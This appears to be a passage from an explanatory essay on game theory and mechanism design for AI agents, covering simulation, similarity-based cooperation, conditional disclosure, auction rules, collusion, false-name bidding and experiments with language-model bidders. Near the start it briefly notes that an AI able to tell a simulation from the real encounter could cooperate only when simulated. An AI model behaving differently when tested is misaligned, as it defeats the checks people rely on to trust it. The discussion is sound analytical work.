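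The theorem assumes that the simulation also predicts the outcome of any random choice the AI makes. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a simulator who learns only the probabilities. In that case, Alice has no reason to pay for a simulation. She is willing to trust an AI that steals up to 20% of the time, since 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0. If she always simulated Bobble, it would steal exactly 20% of the time and expect a payoff of 50, while she would only break even before paying for the simulation.

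The AI must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real encounter, or it could cooperate only in simulations. And Alice needs to know that the code she simulates is the code that will manage her money.

### When simulation does harm

In zero-sum games, the ability to simulate can only help the simulator and hurt the other player. A penalty kicker who could simulate the goalkeeper for free would always shoot to the side the keeper left open. The keeper's best option would then be to dive left, and the kicker would score 93% of the time instead of 80%.

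The ability can also hurt the player who has it. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' games, Ann chooses the row and can simulate Bob, who chooses the column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is strictly dominant for Bob, so Ann chooses Bottom and gets 2. If Bob expects Ann to simulate him, he becomes the leader in a leadership game without having asked to commit. He chooses Right, because she will respond with Top and he will get 2 instead of 1. Ann then gets only 1. Free simulation adds this equilibrium to the original one. If somebody paid Ann to simulate, only the new equilibrium, which is worse for her, would remain.

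Simulation can hurt both players when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people can start a business worth 100 to each, and the first would protect the profits with a password. The second won't try to guess it, because a wrong guess leads to jail. But if the second could easily learn the password by simulating the first, they would steal the money, so the first would refuse to start the business.

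In *recursive joint simulation*, both players' AIs watch a simulation of the same encounter before acting, and the simulated AIs may watch another simulation, and so on. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) proves that this is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less. A folk theorem therefore applies, and some of the new equilibria can be worse than those of the original game. The paper predicts that players would typically still gain, because they would only set up such a system if they expected to benefit.

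### A signal of similarity

Two programs might learn only how similar they are, perhaps from a mediator or because both came from the same code base. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives a single number measuring how different they are, and cooperates if that number is no higher than a threshold its player chose. In the main example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

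If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose Ann lowers hers by a small amount x. The gap grows by x and her threshold falls by x, so her program defects with probability 2x. The larger gap also makes Bob's program defect with probability x. The paper uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so Ann gains 1 when her program defects and loses 3 when Bob's does. On average she gains 2x and loses 3x, so she has no reason to lower her threshold.

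The same signal is too weak to sustain full cooperation when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player now gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so Ann gains about 4x and still loses only about 3x. The highest threshold that both players can share in equilibrium is 2/3, at which each program cooperates two-thirds of the time and each player expects 2.56. If the signal tripled the gap before adding noise, Ann's program would defect with probability 4x and Bob's with probability 3x. She would gain about 8x and lose about 9x, so full cooperation would be an equilibrium again.

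The paper also proves a folk theorem. For any outcome that Tennenholtz's matching programs can reach, some similarity signal supports it in equilibrium, even if the signal can take only two values. But the signal has to suit the outcome. A signal that never varies, for example, leaves only the equilibria of the original game.

Similarity can also make lopsided agreements harder to sustain, since two programs that treat each other differently aren't very similar. The paper proves that, under some natural conditions on the signal, the only Pareto-optimal equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. The proof covers symmetric games in which each player's payoff is the sum of two amounts, one that depends only on their own action and one that depends only on the other player's. This is true of the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, but not of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where defecting gains 2 against a cooperator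 and 1 against a defector.

Players still have to find a cooperative equilibrium. In the paper's experiments, neural networks trained against each other from random starting points generally learned to defect. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partly cooperative equilibria.

None of this requires players to treat their own choice as evidence about the other's, because Ann's threshold changes the signal that Bob's program receives. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) develops a theory that assumes more about how players reason, with similarity affecting how they make decisions. At zero similarity, its equilibria are the symmetric Nash equilibria. In some games, full cooperation becomes the only equilibrium once similarity exceeds 1/2 or 2/3.

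### Between no transparency and full transparency

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats partial transparency more generally. Each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its text. The belief assigns a probability to every program the other player might have submitted, and a fixed map determines it from the program that player did submit. The result is an ordinary program game if the belief always identifies the right program with certainty, while the players are in effect choosing actions in the original game if the belief is the same whatever the other player submits.

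They proved that if no player randomizes in an equilibrium of the original game, it remains an equilibrium under every map. Mutual defection is therefore always an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however much the programs reveal.

They also proved that transparency adds no new outcomes in definite programs if both players have *undetectable deviations*, meaning that a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the player wants. Suppose two programs were in equilibrium and Ann's action was not her best reply to Bob's. She could submit a program that looked the same to Bob's program but played the best reply. Bob's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so Ann would gain, which contradicts the equilibrium.

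If Bob sees only how Ann's program behaves on certain test inputs, she can change how it behaves on all the others, so testing can fail. The tests deter her only if her program can't distinguish them from the real encounter.

To study what happens between the extremes, Duclaux and colleagues used a library of eight programs for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1. The library included an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with, and they called this threshold the program's caution. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removed. Some maps tended to confuse programs that behaved alike, and others confused programs with similar code.

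More transparency supported more cooperation, apart from a few narrow ranges where transparency was low. When the required probability was 0.8 and the map confused programs that behaved alike, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. When the required probability was 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the map instead confused programs with similar code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. In simulated populations where successful programs spread, all runs above the threshold and none below it ended in full cooperation.

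These thresholds depend on the eight programs and the rule for turning beliefs into actions. It isn't known whether, in general, more transparency supports at least as much cooperation as less transparency does, because better information changes how the programs behave. Two of the pairings in the library depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, so Duclaux and colleagues had to assume an answer. With the opposite answer, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold.

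### Disclosure with conditions

Knowing how another player will decide doesn't always reveal what that player knows. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses the example of two countries on the verge of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that North and South dispute a territory worth 100. North offers South a share, and they fight if South refuses. Fighting costs each of them 10, and the winner takes the whole territory. South wins with probability 60% if its army is strong and 20% if it is weak, so fighting is worth 50 to a strong South and 10 to a weak one. Only South knows whether its army is strong, and North thinks there is a 1/4 chance that it is.

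An offer of 50 would always prevent war and leave North with 50. An offer of 10 leaves North with 90 if South is weak, but leads to war if South is strong, in which case North expects 30. Overall, North expects 75 from offering 10, so it makes that offer. If South is strong, both would do better with a settlement that gave South 60 and North 40 than with war. But North can't offer 60 just because South claims to be strong, since a weak South would make the same claim.

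North could send inspectors, but South also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would discover which. If North attacked the right place, it would gain 5 and South would lose 20, but if it attacked the wrong one, it would lose 10. North won't guess, because it would lose 2.5 on average. After an inspection, however, North would offer a strong South 50 and then attack, leaving it with 30, so a strong South would rather fight.

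*Conditional disclosure* solves this problem. South commits to admit the inspectors only if North has committed not to attack the weak point and to give South 60 if South is strong and 10 if South is weak. North then expects 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 90 = 77.5 instead of 75, a strong South gets 60 instead of 50, and a weak South still gets 10.

Players who can make only conditional commitments can reach only outcomes that give them no reason to lie about their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that conditional disclosure removes this restriction. Any feasible payoffs can then arise in equilibrium if each player, whatever its private information, expects at least the payoff the others could hold it to. The players share their private information only with those who have made the agreed commitments, so they can punish anyone else without revealing it.

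They also showed how to do this with programs that simulate each other, as Oesterheld's do, and sometimes disclose and cooperate without checking. If the programs skip the check with probability 0.01, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by submitting a different program.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states may go to war because they can't commit to a peaceful settlement or because they have reasons to misrepresent what they know. Conditional disclosure can remove both causes, but each player has to show that the code it shares will control its behaviour, without that code revealing the secrets it is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of two AIs could inspect each other in a sealed box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything the other side had withheld. *Learning to Negotiate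 via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that different players' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that separately trained neural networks may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

The players may also disagree about the terms. Any share between 50 and 70 for a strong South leaves both countries better off than war would. If South will admit inspectors only in return for 65, and North will commit only to 55, the inspectors stay out, North offers 10, and a strong South fights.

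## Can rules be written so that self-interest is enough?

In an auction, an election or a market, someone other than the players can write the rules in advance, whereas North and South had to find their own way to share information that one of them might misrepresent. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns the players' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. It is *strategy-proof* if reporting truthfully is at least as good for each player as any other report, whatever the others report.

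### Why an honest bid is safe

In a *second-price auction*, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey analysed this auction in 1961. Suppose Ann values a painting at 10 and the highest bid from anyone else is p.

- If p is below 10, Ann gains 10 − p by winning. A bid of 10 wins. Any other winning bid costs her the same, and a bid below p loses the painting.
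- If p is above 10, winning would cost her more than the painting is worth to her. A bid of 10 loses, so she gets 0, and a bid above p would leave her worse off.
- If p is exactly 10, she gets 0 whether she wins or loses.

Bidding 10 is therefore never worse than any other bid, and every other bid is sometimes worse than bidding 10. Bidding 8 forgoes a gain of 1 if p is 9, and bidding 12 costs her 1 if p is 11. Economists call such an action *weakly dominant*.

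In a first-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays its own bid. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If Bob bids half his value, a bid of b from Ann, up to 1/2, wins with probability 2b. If her value is v, her expected gain is 2b(v − b), which is highest when b is v/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to bid half their values, but to find her best bid Ann has to know how Bob bids and how likely he is to have each value, whereas in the second-price auction she needs to know only her own value.

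The proof assumes that other people's information wouldn't change Ann's value for the painting. If the painting might be a forgery and Bob is an expert, a low bid from him suggests that it is one. The proof also assumes that Ann's payoff depends only on whether she wins and what she pays. If she wanted Bob to pay as much as possible, she might bid above her value.

Ann's guarantee holds against any rivals, including irrational ones. But the painting is certain to go to whoever values it most only if every bidder is honest.

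### Paying for the harm to others

In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea to a much wider range of decisions. In the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, or VCG, each player reports how much it values every possible outcome. The mechanism chooses the outcome x with the highest total reported value. Each player then pays for the harm it does to the others, which is the highest total reported value they could have had without it minus their total at x.

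In an auction for one painting, the winner deprives the second-highest bidder of it and so pays the second-highest bid. The losers pay nothing because their presence doesn't change who gets the painting. Suppose instead there are two goods. Ann values each at 5, while Bob values the pair at 8 and has no use for one alone. Ann gets both goods because they are worth 10 to her in total, and she pays 8 because Bob would have gotten the pair without her.

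To see why honesty is weakly dominant, let vᵢ be player i's true values, rⱼ the values that each other player j reports, and Hᵢ the highest total the others could have had without i. Player i's payoff is

vᵢ(x) + Σ rⱼ(x) − Hᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other players. Player i can't affect Hᵢ, so it wants the outcome that makes the first two terms as large as possible. The mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises rᵢ(x) + Σ rⱼ(x). If i reports its true values, these are the same, so the mechanism picks exactly the outcome that i wants.

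### What the designer has to promise

A designer can choose among mechanisms with any number of rounds and any kind of message. The revelation principle, which reduced a conversation to private reports to a mediator, also simplifies this choice. The designer can replace any mechanism with one that asks for the players' private information and then plays their original equilibrium strategies for them. In the first-price example, the new mechanism would ask for each bidder's value and bid half of it. Honest reporting is an equilibrium for the same reason as with the mediator. If the players had dominant strategies in the original mechanism, the new one is strategy-proof.

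To prove that no mechanism can achieve a goal, it is therefore enough to show that no mechanism with honest reports can. But the principle assumes that the designer will still follow the rules after learning the players' reports.

Suppose Sam is selling an item that is worth nothing to him, and the buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Sam's best price is 1/2, which gives him expected earnings of 1/4. But if the buyer refuses, Sam learns that the value is below 1/2 and would like to try again at 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 who expects this will refuse the first offer, because waiting raises the gain from 0.1 to 0.35. Sam can expect to earn 1/4 only if he can bind himself to make no second offer.

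The principle also relies on players having correct beliefs about each other. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who think only a fixed number of steps ahead, as Cai and Wang's students seemed to. The mechanism affects how wrong these traders' beliefs are, so a designer who considers only mechanisms in which traders report honestly may miss a better one.

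### Voting without payments

VCG uses payments to cancel any gain from lying. Without payments, much less is possible. Suppose five committee members each vote for A, B or C, and ties go to the earlier letter. Two members vote for A and two for B. The fifth likes C best and A least. If she votes honestly for C, A wins the tie, so she does better by voting for B, which then wins.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if at least three outcomes are possible, voters may rank them in any order and the rule leaves nothing to chance, the only strategy-proof voting rule is dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. Under any other such rule, a voter can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking. Gibbard's version also covers procedures with several rounds or unusual ballots, where some voter has no dominant strategy unless one voter is a dictator.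 This holds however intelligent the voters are, though voters who know little about each other may find it hard to tell when a lie would help.

Relaxing any of the conditions can remove the incentive to lie. With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof. Drawing one ballot at random and letting it decide is also strategy-proof, although it may choose an option that nearly everyone dislikes. Restricting the preferences people can have also helps. Suppose three housemates want the heating at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, each prefers temperatures closer to their own favourite, and they agree to use the middle of the three temperatures they report. The one who wants 23 can change the result only by reporting less than 20, which would make the house colder.

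### Why a buyer and a seller may fail to trade

VCG payments don't have to add up to zero, which matters when the players have nobody to cover a shortfall. Suppose a buyer values a good at v, parting with it costs the seller c, and each knows only their own number. Under VCG, they trade whenever v exceeds c. The buyer pays c and the seller receives v, so someone else has to contribute v − c, the whole gain from the trade.

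Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent and either could be larger, no mechanism can produce every worthwhile trade without a subsidy if both sides can decline to take part. The result covers mechanisms that rely on equilibrium play as well as those that give each side a dominant strategy.

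In the simplest case, v and c are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Half of all pairs could gain by trading, and those pairs would gain 1/3 on average, so the average possible gain over all pairs is 1/6.

They can't get all of it because the rules must leave buyers and sellers enough to keep them honest. A buyer with value v could claim a slightly lower value, v − δ. It would then trade as often as a buyer who really had that value, and gain δ more each time. To prevent this, the expected payoff from honesty must rise with each step of δ by at least δ times the probability of trading at the lower value. Letting a buyer with value v trade therefore requires leaving more to every buyer with a higher value, and these are a fraction 1 − v of all buyers. Averaged over all cases, buyers must keep at least 1 − v for each trade. By the same argument, sellers must keep at least c for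 each trade.

Together, the two sides need 1 − v + c = 1 − (v − c) per trade, but a trade produces only v − c. Without a subsidy, v − c must therefore average at least 1/2 over the trades that take place. If the two sides trade whenever v exceeds c, the average is only 1/3.

Giving up the trades with the smallest gains raises the average gain per trade while losing the least total gain. If the two trade only when v − c is more than t, the average gain per trade is t + (1 − t)/3, which reaches 1/2 at t = 1/4. They then trade in 9/32 of all cases, so the average gain over all pairs is 9/64, or 84% of the maximum of 1/6.

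Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found a simple procedure that achieves this. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 wherever a trade is possible, so they trade only when v is at least 1/4 more than c. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.6, the buyer offers 0.62 and the seller asks for 0.65, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

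This equilibrium requires each side to predict how the other will bid. If the designer wants honesty to be each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and has no subsidy to offer, they essentially have to set a price in advance and let either side refuse. With a price of 1/2, the two sides trade in a quarter of all cases and gain 1/2 on average when they do. This gives an average gain of 1/8 across all cases, or 75% of what is possible. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a well-chosen fixed price achieves at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

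The theorem assumes that neither side can prove its private information to the other. If both could verify it, as in conditional disclosure, they wouldn't need incentives to report it honestly.

### Bidders who collude

Suppose Ann values a painting at 10, Bob at 8 and Carol at 3. In a second-price auction where all three bid honestly, Ann pays 8. If Bob agrees to stay out, she pays only 3 and can give him 2 of the 5 she saves.

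Bob has no reason to break this agreement. Ann still bids 10, so he could win only by paying 10 for a painting that he values at 8. In a first-price auction, Ann would have to bid just over 3 to save as much, and Bob could then bid 4 and gain 4. The second-price rule, which makes honest bidding safe, therefore also makes collusion more stable. The seller can limit the loss by setting a *reserve price*, below which the painting stays unsold. With a reserve price of 6, Ann would pay 6.

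Collusion doesn't contradict the proof, because Ann's payment to Bob lies outside the mechanism. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explicitly assumes that the rules describe the whole interaction, so no player can later pay or harm another.

When several goods are for sale, bidders who would otherwise lose can gain by colluding. Suppose Carol values one good at 3, Dave values the other at 3, and Bob values the pair at 8. Under VCG, Bob wins if everyone bids truthfully. But if Carol and Dave each bid 8 for the good they want, their total is 16 and they win. The other bidders' total reported value is 8 with or without Carol, so she appears to do them no harm and pays nothing. The same is true of Dave. They get both goods for free, although Bob values them more.

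### One bidder with several names

One person can do this by bidding under two names. In the earlier example, Ann values each of two goods at 5 and pays 8 when Bob values the pair at 8. Suppose she instead bids 5 for one good under one name and 5 for the other good under a second name. Without the first bid, the pair would go to Bob, for a value of 8. With it, the other bidders get a value of 5, all from the good won under the second name. Ann therefore pays the difference, 3, under the first name. She pays 3 under the second name for the same reason, which makes 6 in total.

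If each name bid 8, she would pay nothing, like Carol and Dave. But this is risky, because if someone else bid 7 for one of the goods, she would win it and pay 7 for something she values at 5.

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) proves that no auction where people can bid on bundles can both rule out bidding under false names and always give the goods to those who value them most. To see why, suppose an auction is strategy-proof, gives the goods to those who value them most and charges losers nothing. A winner must then pay the lowest value it could have reported and still won. If it paid more, it would gain by reporting a lower value, and if it paid less, a bidder whose value was just below that amount would gain by exaggerating.

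Suppose Ann values two goods at a and b, and Bob values the pair at c, which is more than either a or b alone. If Ann bids under one name, she wins when a + b exceeds c, and she pays c. If she bids under two names, one for each good, she pays c − b for the first good and c − a for the second, a total of 2c − (a + b), which is less than c whenever she wins.

The seller could prevent this by selling the goods only as a pair in a second-price auction, where an extra bid can never lower the price. Ann would then pay 8 whatever she did. But if two different people each valued one good at 5, Bob would win the pair because he values it at 8, even though the two of them together value the goods at 10.

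In *False-name bidding in first-price combinatorial auctions with incomplete information*, Iwasaki, Katsuragi and Yokoo point out that it is virtually impossible to identify every participant in an internet auction. Software agents make the problem worse. Someone who wants ten human accomplices has to find, pay and trust them, but the owner of a software agent can run ten copies that all pursue the same goal. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 5,000 bidders based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for less than $400, or under 8 cents each. At that price, the main obstacle to using a false name is getting it registered. An auctioneer could make this harder by charging a fee for each name or by checking who owns each agent.

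### An auctioneer who cheats

Suppose Ann bids 10 in a sealed second-price auction and the next bid is 4. The auctioneer could tell her that the second-highest bid was 9, and she would have no way of knowing that this was false. Bidders who suspect such a lie will bid less than their value.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction *credible* if the auctioneer has no incentive to break the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. They studied auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and charge only the winner, with bidders whose private values are independent and come from the same distribution. Among those with sealed bids, only the first-price auction is credible, because the winner knows its own bid and therefore what it should pay. Only the *ascending auction*, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, is both credible and strategy-proof.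 A seller who wants both sealed bids and strategy-proofness therefore has to give up credibility.

In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could still pretend that a rival is bidding against Ann. But the auctioneer doesn't know when she will stop, and if the price rises past her value, she leaves and nobody buys the painting. When the reserve price is set to maximise revenue, an auctioneer who does this loses at least as much on average from missed sales as they gain from higher prices.

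These results depend on the bidders knowing the seller's costs. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if the seller's cost is private, even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible, while an ascending auction can still be.

### Rules that don't depend on beliefs

A designer who relies on equilibrium also has to know what the players believe about each other. For example, in the first-price auction where Bob bids half his value, Ann would never bid more than 0.2 if she learned that his value was at most 0.4.

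*Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) argued that economists had assumed too much common knowledge among players and designers, and asked what a mechanism needs to work whatever the players believe about one another. If the designer's goal specifies exactly one outcome for each combination of preferences, such a mechanism exists only if honesty can be made a best reply to honest opponents, whatever information those opponents have. When each player's value depends only on its own information, this means honesty must be a dominant strategy. With other goals, including some cases where payments have to balance, a mechanism can work whatever the players believe even if the best-reply condition cannot be met.

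Under strategy-proof rules, players therefore don't have to predict each other. They still have to realise that honesty is dominant, or trust someone who tells them so. This trust can be misplaced. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Google wrongly claimed that honest bidding was dominant in its advertising auction.

### Seeing that honesty is best

Suppose Ann values an item at 10 and is bidding for it in an ascending auction, where the price is now 7. If she leaves, she gets 0. If she stays and plans to leave at 10, the worst she can get is also 0. Once the price is above 10, leaving gives her 0 and staying can only give her 0 or a loss. She doesn't need to think about what the other bidders might do.

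In a sealed second-price auction, it is harder for a bidder who values a painting at 10 to see why she shouldn't bid 11. A bid of 11 might win the painting for 5, and a bid of 10 might lose it. To see that 10 is better, she has to compare the two bids against each possible highest rival bid and notice that whenever 11 would win for 5, so would 10.

Li used this difference to define a stronger property. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a player might first depart from it, the worst outcome of following it is at least as good as the best outcome of departing from it. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every player has such a strategy. Li proved that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a player can recognise as dominant if it knows which outcomes each strategy could lead to but can't compare them case by case.

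He also proved that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can achieve exactly what a designer can achieve when it can promise each player only things that player can observe. The ascending auction therefore helps bidders who find the sealed auction confusing as well as bidders who don't trust the auctioneer.

Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, who played in groups of four. Some groups bid in sealed second-price auctions and others in ascending clock auctions. Each group then played a less familiar version of its auction, which added a random amount of up to $3 to the price. Finally, they divided four cash prizes, either by submitting ranked lists or by taking turns choosing. The auction figures are the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. The prize figures are the share of games that ended differently than they would have if everyone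 had played the dominant strategy.

| | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with random amount | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Choosing prizes | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The errors in the sealed auctions were large compared with the profit the winner of an ordinary auction could expect, which was only about $4 if everyone played the dominant strategy. Higher stakes didn't remove the difference. When 404 other students played the prize game once for up to $15, 40% of the games with lists went wrong, compared with 8% of those in which they took turns.

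The experiment doesn't show which feature of the clock helped. *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions* summarises a study by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that repeated the auction part with intermediate versions. People already bid more honestly when they submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock carry them out. Letting them bid on the running clock, which makes the strategy obviously dominant, had no significant further effect. Presentation therefore seems to matter in ways that Li's definition doesn't capture. Li himself noted that giving the right answers is an obviously dominant strategy in any multiple-choice mathematics quiz, however hard the questions are.

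Some goals also have no obviously strategy-proof mechanism. For example, Li proved that when there are three or more people, no such mechanism can reproduce the results of top trading cycles, a procedure in which people who each own a good trade without money.

### Language models as bidders

Shah and colleagues put five language models into auctions that economists had already run with people. Three copies of a model bid against each other, with instructions to maximise expected profit. The table gives the average distance from the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid. The correct bid is the equilibrium bid in the first-price auction and the bidder's value in the second-price auction. Shah and colleagues estimated the human figures from published statistics.

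| Bidders | First-price | Second-price | Most second-price errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.7% | Too high |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | Too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | Too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | Too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | Almost none |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | Too low |

GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost perfectly in both auctions. The three larger models without extended reasoning came closer to the correct bid when honest bidding was the dominant strategy, as people do, but Llama-3-8B did worse. It bid far below its value in second-price auctions, which only made it lose auctions that it could have won at a profit.

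An ascending clock helped the larger models too. In auctions where the bidders' values were correlated, GPT-4o's average error was 10.7% with sealed bids and 0.8% with the clock. Claude's fell from 9.6% to 5.7%, and Gemini's from 8.0% to 1.3% with a clock that didn't show when other bidders dropped out. GPT-5-mini gave the dominant strategy at the start instead of completing the step-by-step procedure, so it had no clock bids to measure.

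GPT-5-mini did make substantial errors when the item had the same unknown value for everyone and each bidder had only a rough estimate of it. Its error on a profit-based measure was 15% in second-price auctions and 30% in first-price auctions. Winning such an auction suggests that the winner's estimate was too high, so bidding the estimate is no longer safe. The proof for private values doesn't apply here, so these errors don't show a failure to recognise a dominant strategy.

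In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) looked more closely at why models bid dishonestly. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, giving each bidder a value from $0 to $49 and asking it to write a short plan before bidding. In sealed second-price auctions, the most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions and 68% of second-price ones.

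Zhu and colleagues then kept the rules the same but changed how the prompt explained them. Under the standard explanation, bids differed from the bidder's value by $3.20 on average. Describing what happens when a bidder wins and when it loses reduced this gap to $1.29, and stating that the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays reduced it to $1.95. Asking the models to think about the worst case had no clear effect, and asking them to think about their opponents increased the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. The evidence for the two improvements is moderate, because neither is significant at the 5% level after correcting for the 20 prompts tested.

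The plans were a poor guide to why the bids improved. Bids became more honest after the explanation that the bid doesn't set the price, but none of the 600 plans written after that explanation repeated the point.

A model can also bid dishonestly without affecting who wins. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran a strategy-proof mechanism 30 times with each of two models. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid always equaled its value of 90. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and only one was honest, but the item still went to the right bidder in all 30 runs. An early analysis understated Llama 4 Scout's honesty because the software sometimes read a reasoning step's number as the bid.

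Zhu and colleagues also tested four newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the standard explanation, their bids differed from their values by only 3 cents on average, and many of their plans included a proof that honesty is dominant. When Zhu and colleagues reworded the payment rule to say that the winner pays a "price to win" determined by the other bids, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid honestly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24 and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, although this auction was not first-price.

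## Which improvements need no forecast of how the agents will bargain?

Two drivers in Chicken could sign a binding agreement to toss a coin for who gives way. With the original payoffs, the agreement is worth 3 to each, but a driver who is sure that the other will swerve expects 5 without it. If both are this confident, neither will sign, and they crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that the drivers may lie about what they expect, because a driver who claims to expect the better outcome can hold out for more.

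A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, whatever the parties' original strategies were. The parties can therefore accept it without agreeing on what would have happened otherwise.

### A different game, played the same way

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for players who each delegate to a representative, such as an AI system, whose strategic abilities they trust. By default, the players tell their representatives to play the original game as well as they can, but they could instead agree to have them play a different game. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if its outcome is certain to be at least as good for every player as the original game's outcome would have been, and is strictly better for someone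 in at least one possible case.

Comparing the two outcomes requires some assumptions about the representatives. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never take strictly dominated actions and that they play strategically equivalent games in the same way. Two games are equivalent, or *isomorphic*, if we can pair up their actions so that each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of its payoffs in the other, plus a constant. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally: if neither game has strictly dominated actions, some such pairing maps the outcome of one to the outcome of the other.

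The definition of a strategic agent does not require a representative to play isomorphic games the same way. Isomorphic games have the same best replies and the same equilibria, but a representative that used the names of the actions to choose between equilibria could play them differently.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken. Bob has a third action, conceding, which gives Ann 8 and leaves him with nothing:

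| | Bob goes straight | Bob swerves | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes straight** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Ann swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Swerving is always better for Bob than conceding, so he never concedes. Now suppose each driver writes "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit to actions and payments that depend on what they wrote:

| | Bob writes "straight" | Bob writes "swerve" |
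|---|---|---|
| **Ann writes "straight"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Ann writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only Ann writes "straight", Bob concedes and she pays him 3 of her 8. If both write "straight", they draw lots, and they crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the new game is isomorphic to the old one without Bob's third action. In both games, going straight is better for a driver only if the other driver goes straight with probability below 1/6. No payoff is lower than before. A driver who is sure that the other will give way expects 5 in either game, and so loses nothing by agreeing to the new one. If both drivers are sure of this and go straight, each gets −2 instead of −9.

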